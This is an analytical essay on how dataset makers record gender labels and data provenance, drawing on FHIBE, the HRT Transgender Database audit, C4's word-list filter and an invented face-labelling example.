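Arzberger and colleagues draw three tactics from this work. A designer can confront herself with her own labels, use the system to examine how she judges things, and reconsider when an unexpected result makes her uncomfortable. The tactics changed some decisions. Arzberger noticed that she was using red to make a toy more feminine, although she might have used it on a car to suggest masculinity.

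The study therefore gives some support to the idea that examining labels makes people notice assumptions and act on them. But it is one designer's account of her own thinking, and she was already interested in gender norms. Arzberger and colleagues concede that an ordinary design process might have led to similar toys, and that other people may not find them ambiguous.

The 50% target is also a problem because it keeps part of the assumption that Arzberger wanted to escape. A toy halfway between masculine and feminine is still on a scale with two ends, like IBM's gender scores for faces. Teachable Machine also relies on a model already trained on other people's pictures, so its scores mixed her associations with theirs. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that anything that provokes reflection will do. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the scores still don't measure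 her bias.

Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that most of this work was introspection, which the three of them later discussed together. The team in *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) came closer to what Miceli and colleagues have in mind. Its members kept records while building World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from different cultures. Months after they finished collecting data, nine of them wrote structured reflections, which the team analysed together. Both projects were run by researchers who had chosen to reflect, so they are weak evidence about what a contractor with a deadline would do.

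### Why colleagues listen to numbers

Noticing an assumption achieves little if nobody else will listen. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, 57 of them men, about how they deal with ethics at work. The group included developers, researchers and activists, many with no special responsibility for ethics. Widder argues that technologists take an ethical concern more seriously when it is expressed as a measurement or backed by an outside authority than when a colleague speaks from experience.

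His explanation is that a number seems independent of the person who reports it. The *Gender Shades* audit reported error rates, and witnesses have cited it before the US Congress. Someone who describes her own experience has an obvious standpoint, so colleagues can dismiss her as an unusual case. Those colleagues have a standpoint too, but most of the team shares it, so nobody asks them to account for it.

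One of Widder's interviewees was the only woman of colour on a team developing virtual reality software. She asked for hands in different skin colours, first citing research on why diversity brings users back and then explaining that she had seen white hands where her own should have been. She was reluctant to push too hard in case people attributed her view to her identity. She was told that nobody had asked for the feature, and the team made the hands grey.

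This case only partly fits Widder's argument. The appeal to research failed too, so cost or a lack of customer demand may explain the refusal just as well as distrust of personal experience. Widder found some interviewees through other interviewees, and some talked to him after employers had ignored their concerns, so the interviews show that this kind of dismissal happens but not how often.

In another interview, an engineer complained that filling in a model card was "subjective", because someone else might give different answers, and said his team was automating as much of it as possible. Inconsistent answers do make models harder to compare. But if two people describe a system's gender categories differently, at least one has probably made an assumption the other didn't, and automation would hide the disagreement. Having two people fill in that part of the card separately would be a simple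 form of reflexivity.

Technologists also have good reason to trust measurements, since other people can repeat them. Widder wants to keep measurements but proposes "humble technical practices", in which people who present numbers also explain what the numbers leave out and direct their audience to people with relevant experience.

### Four objections

Reflexive work can leave evidence that others can check, although nobody can verify a team's claim to have thought hard about gender. *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study* (2019) recommends taking notes and seeking criticism from colleagues throughout a project, and dated notes would show whether the categories changed after a discussion. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) recommends that researchers who involve communities in AI projects also document refusals to take part. Working relations are even easier to check because contracts,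 pay rates and emailed instructions are on file. The objection that reflexivity can't be verified therefore applies much more strongly to introspection and positionality statements than to a record of who decided what.

The worry that reflexivity will become a ritual is more serious. Miceli and colleagues warn that if regulators demand only documents, companies may treat the task as an administrative exercise. Many of Widder's interviewees already regarded ethics questionnaires and model cards as a chore. Involving more people doesn't necessarily help. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines a playbook for involving many stakeholders in documenting datasets, and finds that it gives them predefined roles and very clear tasks. People in such roles can improve the document without getting a chance to question its purpose.

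Writing documentation without thinking also undermines reflexivity more than disclosure. A positionality statement written this way is close to useless, whereas a datasheet can still contain the number of annotators and their pay.

Disclosure of identity can also expose people. If a team of five reports that one annotator is non-binary, colleagues will know who it is, and perhaps the client will too. Removing the link between people and their answers protects them, but it can also prevent them from withdrawing those answers later. This happened in an example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting who annotated a dataset, where the dataset's makers kept no such link.

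Much of this risk is avoidable because a reflexive record does not have to list identities. Researchers can record that the annotators were paid per picture and could not change the categories. This helps readers understand a gender label more than knowing the annotators' own genders would, and it does not expose anyone. Identity matters more when researchers want to know whether different groups label differently, but even then they can often report totals.

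The last objection is that the work falls on those with the least power. At Emérita, someone checks the team's work and records who was responsible for each error, even if the team fixes it before the client notices. Workers in that position have good reason not to write down their doubts. In Widder's study, a machine learning engineer who was the only woman on her team once worked out the paperwork for releasing a product, and her colleagues left it to her from then on.

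Records can also protect the weaker party. Action Data's founder used written agreements to stop clients from adding demands later, and Miceli and colleagues hope shared documentation will make it easier for workers to raise concerns. This is more likely to work if the client does most of the writing. In 2020 Miceli and colleagues argued that annotation begins when clients turn their needs into instructions, so clients should record those instructions and how they resolved unclear cases. In the Sofia project, only the client knew why it wanted "male or female", and the intern at Action Data suspected that clients preferred contractors who didn't ask too many questions.

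## What to record about a gender category

Gender labels are usually documented in a few words. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), which tests AI systems for bias about healthcare workers, uses the labels in FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face images, and describes them as "gender (male and female)". Some brevity is reasonable when summarising someone else's dataset, but the paper does explain why FairFace's seven race categories suited the study.

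A full record would fill about half a page. It would cover why the makers collected gender, what they meant by it, which values they allowed and where those values came from, who assigned the values and on what evidence, how the makers settled disagreements, who is missing from the result, and which uses they rule out.

### What the existing forms cover

Datasheets and data statements include questions about some of this, and CrowdWorkSheets adds questions about annotators. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) reviewed 220 speech datasets and then wrote further questions for recordings in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*. Only 3% of those datasets included non-binary speakers.

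| Item | Existing questions that come closest | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for collecting gender | Datasheet: why the makers created the dataset | Why it needs gender labels |
| Concept | Datasheet: how the makers identified groups. Speech datasheet: how they defined them | Whether the label means sex, self-identified gender or perceived gender |
| Values and their source | Datasheet: a description of the labels | Where the list of values came from |
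| Who assigned them, and from what | Datasheet: who collected the data, and whether people reported it or someone inferred it. Data statement: who the annotators were. CrowdWorkSheets: their exact instructions | What annotators went by in practice |
| Disagreement | CrowdWorkSheets: any analysis of disagreement. Speech datasheet: how consistent transcribers were | Little, if makers apply these questions to gender |
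| Who is missing | Datasheet: whether the makers removed items. Speech datasheet: why some recordings did not go in | What kinds of people the makers removed |
| Uses ruled out | Datasheet: tasks to avoid | Limits specific to gender |

None of these forms has a specific question about why gender was collected, where the values came from or what kinds of people were removed. A careful team could still add this information in the space for other comments at the end of each part of the datasheet, but a team that had never thought about it would leave the space blank, roughly as Miceli and colleagues predicted.

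The reason for recording gender should come first because it settles much of what else to document. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) want makers of image datasets to write a purpose statement before they collect anything, setting out their motivation, the people they hope to include and the uses they will permit. They worry that makers who write documentation afterwards can adjust their account to fit the data they ended up with. They also suggest peer review of the statement, much as some journals accept a study's design before it has results. Writing down why it needs gender labels might show a team that it needs them only for its test set.

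A datasheet can identify the concept of gender it uses in a few words. The datasheet for *VisoGender* (2023), a set of 690 pictures of people at work, describes the label as "perceived gender presentation". Its makers add that their own biases influenced their judgments and that they may have misgendered people. The datasheet in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) contains the sentence "Perceived gender was gathered from preferred pronouns." This mixes what an observer sees with what a person states. The pictures come from Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA, and a reader can't tell from that sentence whether somebody looked up each person's pronouns or guessed them from the picture. If somebody looked them up, the labels are better than the datasheet suggests.

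Scheuerman and colleagues recommend that makers publish the guidelines their annotators followed, including which features led them to choose "woman". If annotators relied on long hair, a system trained on their labels may mostly learn to detect long hair.

They also recommend putting limits on gender-related uses into the licence. The Iranian Face Database's licence, for example, forbids users to publish its pictures of women. A licence has a practical advantage over a warning in a datasheet, because makers who license their data know whom to tell if they later change the gender categories or withdraw the dataset.

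### An invented example: 600 missing faces

Suppose a company wants to test software that counts the women and men who enter a shop. Three annotators label each of 10,000 faces "male" or "female", and the company keeps only the 9,400 faces on which all three agree. The company and all the numbers here are invented. The usual entry in its documentation would be:

> Gender: male/female. Three annotators per image. 9,400 images.

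A full entry might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | A client wants to count women and men entering its shops. We needed labelled pictures to test the software. |
| Concept | Perceived gender. We did not ask the people in the pictures. |
| Values and source | "Male" and "female". The client chose them to match its sales reports. Annotators could not answer "unsure". |
| Who and from what | Three contractors judged each face from a picture of the head and shoulders. We gave no guidance on borderline cases. Several told us they went by hair length. |
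| Disagreement | We dropped every picture without a unanimous label. All 30,000 individual judgments are in a separate file. |
| Who is missing | 600 people. By majority vote, 300 of them are women with short hair. The full 10,000 pictures include 1,000 such women. |
| Uses ruled out | Deciding any individual's gender. Any claim about how the software treats transgender or non-binary people. |

Three annotators choosing between two values always produce a majority. They split two to one on each of the 600 faces, so the company could have kept those faces and used the majority label.

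Now suppose the software agrees with the labels on 95% of the 9,400 faces, or 8,930 of them. If it agrees with the majority label on a share *a* of the missing 600, its accuracy on all 10,000 faces is

(8,930 + 600*a*) / 10,000

This could be anything from 89.3%, if it gets all the missing faces wrong, to 95.3%, if it gets them all right. A reader can't narrow that range from the short entry.

The missing faces may have little effect on the result. If each annotator pressed the wrong key 2% of the time, at random, about 590 of the 10,000 faces would get a split vote. Those faces would be no harder than the rest, so the software would do about as well on them and the true figure would stay close to 95%.

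But the annotators in this example went by hair length, so the missing faces are not a random selection. Suppose the software matches the majority label on only 60% of them. Accuracy then falls only slightly, from 95% on the faces the company kept to 92.9% on all 10,000. However, the software makes 470 errors on the kept faces and 240 on the dropped ones, so the company has hidden a third of the errors by discarding 6% of the pictures.

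The effect on short-haired women is larger. If the software is right about 90% of the 700 who remain in the test set and 40% of the 300 who don't, its true positive rate for the whole group is 75%, but the published test would show 90%. That figure would be too high for the shop, where the software also classifies people with ambiguous faces. Unanimous labels can also be wrong, since all three annotators can mistake the same trans woman for a man.

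PubFig's makers used the same rule. The passage that Scheuerman and colleagues quote from them reports over 125,000 confirmed labels but not how many were discarded. The practice is fairly common. Andrews and colleagues list FairFace among the datasets whose makers discarded images without agreement on a label, and they warn that this can remove people who don't fit stereotypes, such as multi-ethnic people. A majority vote keeps the images but hides the disagreement. Publishing the individual judgments solves both problems and takes almost no extra work, because the makers already have them.

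### Pronouns instead of gender in Sony's FHIBE

Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The dataset's purpose, according to the first answer in its datasheet (Hutiri and Hoag (2025), *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*), is to test the fairness and robustness of systems that process images of people.

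For the dataset described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) asked people for their pronouns but not their gender identity or sex. They reasoned that pronouns are more likely to be public already, while gender identity and sex can be very sensitive, especially for gender minorities. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's lead author adds that a dataset with no sensitive attributes would be useless for testing fairness. Collecting only pronouns was a compromise between protecting people's privacy and being able to test for fairness.

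The dataset has six pronoun categories, and people could choose more than one or decline to answer. If someone wrote their own answer, the published data contains only "Not Listed", to protect their privacy. Because pronouns can change, the team recorded them separately for each picture. It also told the companies supplying the data not to check pronouns against appearance. Checkers who disagreed with someone's description of their own visible hair type could add a second opinion, but the original answer stayed in the data.

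People also described their hair, facial hair, make-up and clothing. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she/her/hers". Xiang and colleagues used the hair descriptions to trace the gap to greater variety in those people's hairstyles. A developer with only a gender column might have collected more pictures of women, but the hair data lets them work on making the model more accurate when a person's hairstyle changes.

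FHIBE's record also has weaknesses. Pronouns are not the same as gender, since some non-binary people use "she" or "he", and a trans person who isn't out may give the pronouns that other people expect. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless use pronouns to draw conclusions about gender bias, which is reasonable for most people in the dataset but less reasonable for the people whom recording pronouns was partly meant to protect.

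Sony also used the two-category scheme when it counted annotators' pronouns to check that the group was diverse. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), an annotator who chose neither "she/her/hers" nor "he/him/his", or who chose both, counted as half a person in each group. This rule affected only the recruitment tally, not the labels on pictures. Still, an entirely non-binary group of annotators could have counted as evenly split between women and men. Readers can spot this problem only because Sony wrote the rule down, which is a reason to keep such records.

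A self-report also has to come from the person in the picture. Some people may have submitted pictures of strangers for the money, in which case a "self-reported" pronoun is the submitter's guess. Sony removed 3,848 pictures on this suspicion. A specialist then searched online for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 (3.5%). Some of them may have posted their own pictures, but Sony removed all 14 as well.

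Sony paid nearly $308,500 for pictures and about $450,000 in fixed costs, or about $74 per published picture, not counting the time of the 25 staff who worked on the project. A small laboratory could not afford to copy the whole project, but adding a pronoun question to an existing survey would cost far less, because much of Sony's spending went on quality checks, legal work and pictures it later rejected.

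### A definition that follows the SAGER guidelines

The Sex and Gender Equity in Research (SAGER) guidelines, published in 2016, cover how research papers in general should report sex and gender. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, a 2026 study of ten language models, follows these guidelines and defines gender in one paragraph. The researchers showed each model short phrases written in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender.

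Besides the definition, they recorded why they chose their labels and how they applied them. They wrote "girl" and "boy" because the imaginary writers were children, and avoided "female" and "male" because those words more often refer to sex. When a model described a transgender writer, they used the writer's stated gender, so a trans man counted as a boy. When a model gave two equally likely genders, they kept both as separate data points.

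To calculate averages, they coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5. Like IBM's gender scores, this puts non-binary halfway between the other two. A model that always answered "non-binary" would have the same average, 0.5, as a model that answered "girl" half the time and "boy" half the time. The study's measure of how far a model departs from a stereotype is an average distance from 0 or 1, so it doesn't distinguish these models either.

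This study defines gender well, but its coding loses one of the three values, non-binary. A full record should therefore include what happens to each value in the analysis. The researchers reported their coding and published the raw data, so anyone who prefers to count non-binary answers separately can do so.

### Self-identified or perceived gender

Researchers disagree about which concept to record. Andrews and colleagues argue for asking people directly, because people know their own gender and a wrong guess can hurt them. They recommend letting people choose several categories, add their own and update their answers later, and they advise against calling the last option "other". They also give a legal reason for asking. Under data protection laws such as the EU's, people can request the information a company holds about them, which may include what it has inferred, so a company that guesses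 gender might have to tell a customer that it has recorded the wrong one.

Scheuerman and colleagues, who also favour self-identification, acknowledge two practical problems. Makers may not be able to collect enough pictures this way, and people's answers may be too varied for a computer vision system to use. The first problem nearly rules out self-identification for training sets with billions of pictures from the web, but it matters much less for test sets, which can be small. Makers can deal with the second by keeping the detailed answers and grouping them for analysis, as long as they record how they grouped them.

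The reason to record perceived gender is that discrimination often depends on how other people see someone, as with Dong and Wang's employer reading names on résumés. An image system likewise receives only the picture. Andrews and colleagues oppose inferring gender from pictures, partly because doing so treats gender as something visible. But a label that means "recruiters take this person for a man" describes how recruiters see the person, so it can be accurate even if the person is a woman. A later user may shorten the label to "man", so the column name, as well as the documentation, needs to specify perceived gender.

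Sometimes a study needs both kinds of information. With FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, often misgendered people whose hairstyles were unusual for their pronouns, such as people with long hair who use "he/him/his". They needed the stated pronouns to know that the model was wrong and the hair data to see why. Labels from annotators might have hidden the problem, since the same hairstyles can mislead annotators.

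To record appearance without guessing at identity, Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that annotators could mark visible features, such as long hair or make-up, or describe a person's expression as feminine or masculine. Visible features seem the better choice, because calling an expression feminine depends on the annotator's idea of femininity, while marking long hair mostly doesn't.

### Sex

The UK government commissioned the sociologist Alice Sullivan to review how data on sex and gender are collected, and her first report was published in March 2025. The Sullivan Review recommended that public bodies collect data on sex by default, that questions about sex refer to sex at birth, and that any question about gender identity be separate. The review covered official statistics and research, so it doesn't settle what the makers of AI datasets should do, but its reasoning applies to some of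 them.

Sex affects the risk of many diseases and how people respond to some drugs, so a medical dataset that records only gender identity will sometimes lack information a doctor needs. Sex at birth also keeps the same meaning over time, which makes long-run comparisons easier. A single question that mixes sex with gender identity gives answers that are hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 patients in a medical dataset are transgender. With a mixed column, nobody could find those 50 to check whether a system works worse for them, and people on either side of disagreements about sex and gender could object to that.

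The argument is weaker for faces and voices. Neither a camera nor a prejudiced employer detects sex at birth. Bodies clearly affect voices, but a trans man who has taken testosterone may have a deep voice and "female" as his sex at birth, so researchers who care about pitch would do better to measure it directly. Andrews and colleagues raise a different objection, that datasets often treat sex and gender as interchangeable and so leave out intersex people, whose bodies don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. Sullivan's separate questions would address the confusion of sex and gender, but a sex question with only two answers would still fit some intersex people badly.

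Separate questions let a researcher study the 50 patients, but they also create a privacy problem. If one column contains sex at birth and another contains gender identity, anyone with the file, including someone hostile, can find most of the transgender people in it by looking for rows where the two differ.

Recording only pronouns reduces this risk but does not remove it. Hutiri and Hoag warn that information about pronouns could lead to discrimination in some places. FHIBE has an average of six pictures per main subject, taken between 2011 and 2024, and records pronouns for each picture. If a subject's pronouns changed over those years and they reported the change, the dataset would show it alongside pictures of their face.

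Sony let people decline to give pronouns or choose whichever answer felt safe, and they can withdraw from the dataset at any time. Users must request access and agree not to identify anyone. Hutiri and Hoag compare the risk that remains after these precautions to that of posting pictures and personal information on social media. This comparison is less reassuring for a trans person who avoids posting such things, and a user could still break the agreement and identify someone.

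Sony published only totals for its most sensitive information, including disability and pregnancy. Makers of a medical dataset could do the same for gender identity, or let approved researchers run tests on the column without copying it. Either would make independent checks harder, but that seems justified when the alternative is a searchable list of transgender patients.

### Recording nothing

Dataset makers can avoid many of these problems by not recording gender. Labels that were never recorded can't be leaked, and a face-matching system doesn't need them to work. The HRT Transgender Faces database, built from pictures taken during hormone treatment, had no gender labels, but it was still unsafe because being included revealed that a person was transgender. Its makers have since removed it from their website.

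The main drawback of leaving gender out is that nobody can compare results for women and men. Andrews and colleagues point out that the system can still misjudge people who are invisible in the data. They also note that guidance from the UK's data protection regulator allows organisations to collect sensitive attributes to check for fairness.

Leaving gender out of a dataset also doesn't stop others from adding it later. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, came without information about the people in it, so researchers who wanted to study bias had annotators guess their gender. The same happened more than once with Labeled Faces in the Wild. In both cases, the omission led to labels based on appearance, the kind that critics of gender labels like least.

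A reasonable compromise is to leave gender out of training data that doesn't need it, and to ask volunteers for it in a smaller test set. Makers who decide against collecting gender should still record that decision. Among the databases that Scheuerman and colleagues examined, only FERET, which dates from 1993, came with a reason for having no gender labels. Its makers said that at that stage they cared mainly about how well software performed on a large number of people. The reason is thin, but later users can learn from it that the makers had not checked how the software performed for women and men. Makers today could also say whether they object to other people adding gender labels to the pictures later.

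## What to record about where the data came from

A dataset with no gender labels can still contain assumptions about gender. The makers of FER-2013, a collection of faces for studying expressions, found pictures through Google searches that included words for gender, age or ethnicity. Scheuerman and colleagues could not tell from the documentation how the makers chose those words. If they searched for "woman", Google's ranking determined which women the dataset included, and people who open the files today could not tell.

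Provenance is the record of where data and labels came from and what people did to them. For data about people, it covers each step from the original source to the latest reuse, and an assumption about gender can enter at any step.

| Link | What to record | A gender assumption that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the material came from, and when | The web shows women and men as they are |
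| Selection | The search terms or rules that decided who got in | Every trans person takes hormones |
| Consent | What people knew and agreed to, and how they can withdraw | Someone who is openly trans on one website has agreed to be so everywhere |
| Filtering | What the makers removed, by what rule, and how much | Writing about sex or sexuality is obscene |
| Annotation instructions | The exact wording that annotators received | An onlooker can tell who is "male or female" |
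| Reuse | Who received copies, and for what | The gender a person had in old pictures is still theirs |

The first assumption fails because web data links nursing with women more often than with men, as one of the 30 dataset makers interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) pointed out. As for reuse, the makers of Cohn-Kanade, another set of facial expressions, did not label individual images by gender or race, but Scheuerman and colleagues found that other researchers still used it to classify people's identities.

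Mistakes made early in building a dataset are hard to fix later. For example, annotators can't label people whom the search missed, however good their instructions are.

### Thirty-eight people on YouTube

Around 2011, a student showed Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, a time-lapse video of someone transitioning with hormone replacement therapy (HRT). Ricanek thought no existing software could recognise the person afterwards. According to The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017), he wanted to know whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border. His team collected similar videos that trans people had posted on YouTube to help one another, and turned them into the HRT Transgender Database.

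Mahalingam and Ricanek (2013), in *Is the eye region more reliable than the face?*, introduced the dataset and its hormone-based definition of a transgender person. The definition fits the videos the team had found much better than it fits trans people. "People whose faces changed during hormone therapy" would have described the data accurately without defining who is transgender. The study found that software using only the area around the eyes matched people better than software using the whole face.

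The makers recorded that the videos followed 38 people for between several months and three years. The number of pictures is less clear. *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (2014), a later paper on the dataset, gives more than 1.2 million. The project's web page gave an average of 278 per person, or about 10,600 in all. Perhaps the larger figure includes every video frame and the smaller one only a selection. The difference matters to anyone trying to repeat the experiments, and a version history would explain it.

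### What the audit found

Os Keyes, who wrote *The Misgendering Machines*, and the librarian Jeanie Austin later investigated the dataset's history. For *Feeling fixes* (2022), they used North Carolina's public records law to obtain about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017 and compared them with what the team had told journalists and people in the dataset.

| The team's account | What Keyes and Austin found |
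|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse | None of the videos they could identify had one |
| The team contacted the people who made the videos | No record of any contact, and a 2015 email acknowledging that the team lacked written consent |
| The team shared only links | A Dropbox folder of complete videos, still open without a password in April 2021 |
| The team stopped sharing in 2014 | Other researchers getting access as late as 2017 |

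The evidence about whether the team contacted people in the videos is the weakest of the four. The team said it collected the videos in 2011 and 2012, and the university had only fragments of email from before 2014, so requests for permission could have been lost. Ricanek also told The Verge that his team contacted people only "as a courtesy" and might have included those who didn't reply. But a woman in the dataset told The Verge that nobody had contacted her, and the emails included complaints from others.

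Ricanek has since replied to the audit in VentureBeat's *How a flawed biometrics research project singled out LGBTQ+ individuals* (2022). He accepts that not everyone consented and says he probably wouldn't do the work again. He also says that his team used the pictures only to test software, never to train it, and that he didn't know about the Dropbox folder, which a postdoctoral researcher had set up. The emails show that he received copies of messages about the folder, but he may have overlooked them.

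Another exchange, in February 2015, is harder to excuse. Mahalingam told Ricanek that 13 videos had gone offline and that the team could not share those images without the user's permission. She asked whether she could send cropped images to a researcher anyway, and he agreed. If the dataset had really been a list of links, people could have left it by deleting their videos, but copying the files took away that choice.

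No ethics board considered any of this, because the university had not thought the project needed review. Its rules require review if researchers could identify individuals from the data. Keyes and Austin traced 29 of the videos, and for 17 of them they found a name, an email address or another account. They wrote to seven people to tell them about the dataset, but none replied.

The data was also shared widely. The team approved all 16 requests it received, which came from 15 institutions in seven countries and included some from psychology, marketing and business studies. Several recipients seem to have passed copies on. A Norwegian project used the data without requesting it, presumably getting it through a collaborator in India. Some papers print people's "before" pictures beside their "after" pictures, which publicly ties them to a gender they may have left behind. Keyes and Austin decline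 to cite those papers to avoid spreading the images further.

In *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril writes that only one of the 16 recipients felt uneasy about the data. Keyes and Austin's audit found one trans researcher who had decided against using it, but the audit can't show that no other recipient felt uneasy, because many never replied.

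The team did keep one good record, the release agreements that recipients had to complete. Keyes and Austin used these forms to trace the copies. A provenance record like this also makes a recall possible, but the few recipients who answered said Ricanek had never asked for the copies back.

Provenance records can also put people at risk. In their audit, Keyes and Austin identified people from a list of video addresses, and someone hostile could do the same. Makers need such a list to honour removal requests, so they should keep it but not publish it.

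### Thirty million missing web pages

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web text that Google researchers used to train T5, a language model. They started with an April 2019 copy of much of the public web and filtered it. One filter removed pages with fewer than five sentences. Another removed any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude searches.

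In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the word list. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion words and punctuation marks to 156 billion, which is about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Such a rule is more likely to remove a detailed medical article than a short advertisement.

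Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, including "transgender", "non-binary", "woman" and "gay", and calculated how strongly each went with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, amounts to

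log [ P(removed, given the term) / P(removed) ]

A term's score is zero if the list removes pages with that term at the average rate, and positive if the list removes them more often. If the list removed 8% of all pages and 16% of pages with some term, that term's score would be log 2.

Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the highest scores. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of these pages fit the list's own standard for removal, but the list also removed a lot of ordinary writing about gay people's lives. The sample is small, so the percentages could easily be off by ten percentage points.

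The list also removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These estimates come from software that infers dialect from vocabulary. The software was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge longer pages, but such errors seem unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

C4 is better evidence about sexual orientation than about gender identity, because the finding Dodge and colleagues stress is about sexual orientation. But the list also includes the word "sex", which bears directly on gender, so the filter would have removed a page about sex discrimination law or sex differences in heart disease. T5's builders also drew its English vocabulary from C4, so T5 has no single unit for "sex" and splits it into "s" and "ex".

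Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on such text will work worse for the people it leaves out. This is plausible, but they showed only what the filter removed. They didn't train a model on each version and compare them, so the effect on users still needs to be tested.

C4's makers published their code, and the filter's word list was public, but running the code cost thousands of dollars. Anyone could see that the list contained "sex", but somebody had to look at the removed pages to find out that most of them were not mainly sexual. A provenance record should therefore include what each filter removed as well as the rule.

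### Training text since C4

Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering web text with word lists, and at least one later corpus used a different method. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, whose makers identified adult content by web address. They used a list that schools use to control internet access, which contains about 3.7 million adult sites and pages. Under this method, a hospital's page about sex differences can stay in the corpus.

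However, blocking websites instead of words may still build in an assumption about what counts as adult. The list can cover whole sites where users post their own material, including some social networks, so a support forum for trans teenagers could be left out of the data because of what other people post on the same site. The list's maintainer also updates it two or three times a week, so nobody could work out which pages it blocked from a record that names the list but not the date.

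Filters that judge the quality of writing can have a similar effect. In interviews that Zhao and colleagues did in late 2023 and early 2024, a dataset maker said that such filters remove African American and Hispanic varieties of English because they don't look like perfect English. So three years after C4's problems became public, at least some dataset makers knew about such problems and still had them. The EU now requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train general-purpose models, but a list of sources would not show what the filters removed.

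### Design documents and diaries

In the 2020 version of their proposal, Gebru and colleagues say they don't intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, although makers should write a new datasheet for each new version. A datasheet does include questions about consent, ethical review and whether people can withdraw, so Ricanek's team would have had to address much of what went wrong. But even if they had answered stage by stage, as Gebru and colleagues ask, they would have been writing for outside readers and could have given roughly the account Ricanek gave The Verge in 2017. Keyes and Austin learned more from the emails in which the team discussed requests for the data as they came in.

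In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google propose documenting each stage of a dataset's development, as software engineering teams do for their projects. The dataset's makers would write a requirements specification, a design document, an implementation diary, a testing report and a maintenance plan, and other people would review some of these.

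In the requirements specification, makers explain who needs the data and why. Ricanek's team would have had to write down the scenario of a terrorist taking hormones, and a reviewer could have asked how likely it was. In the design document, makers set out their assumptions and trade-offs, so a definition of "transgender" belongs there. Some of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees objected that the two gender categories usual in medical data leave many people out, yet makers felt compelled to use categories they thought inadequate. A design document would record that objection for later users, who would otherwise see only a column with two values.

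The diary covers how the makers carried out the design, why they did it that way and what surprised them. An invented entry for C4, using figures close to those that Dodge and colleagues later found, might read:

> On 3 May I applied the word list, which removed 30 million pages. I read 100 of them. About 30 were sexual, and the rest were mostly medicine, law and news. The list removes pages about gay people far more often than average. "Sex" seems to cause a lot of this, but I left the word on the list because training starts on Friday.

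The last sentence is the most useful to a later user, but it is also the one an employee is least likely to write if outsiders will read it. A team could keep the full diary private and publish a summary, though readers would then have to trust the summary.

Hutchinson and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, so we don't yet know whether busy teams would keep such a diary honestly. Diaries also get lost, and Keyes and Austin warn that researchers take unwritten knowledge with them when they leave. They also found that a change of email system had wiped out the most important years of email. Storing the diary with the dataset would help with both problems.

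None of these documents does much about copies of the data that have already been shared. Dataset makers told Zhao and colleagues that they can't track who uses their data, since a citation may refer to the data or only to an idea in the paper. Keyes and Austin want recipients to have obligations as well. A release agreement could require recipients to report any further sharing and to delete their copies on request. It would not bind people who get the data secondhand, but it would give recipients a reason to refuse to pass it on.

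### Whether web-scale data is too big to document

Nobody can document C4 person by person. Most of its 365 million pages don't identify their author's gender, and Dodge and colleagues consider guessing it both infeasible and ethically questionable. Even if it were possible, keeping a file of which web authors are transgender would be dangerous.

A provenance record doesn't need a line for each person, because gender assumptions enter a corpus like C4 mainly through a handful of rules. One entry about one word list can explain why 30 million pages are missing. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where web text came from, what it contains and what the makers excluded. Sampling keeps this work manageable. By reading 1,000 removed pages chosen at random, makers could estimate the harmless share to within about three percentage points, whether the filter had removed 30 million pages or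 30 billion.

If one removed page in 1,000 mentions non-binary people, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one such page. To get enough pages about small groups, makers can search the removed pages for relevant terms, then sample from the results.

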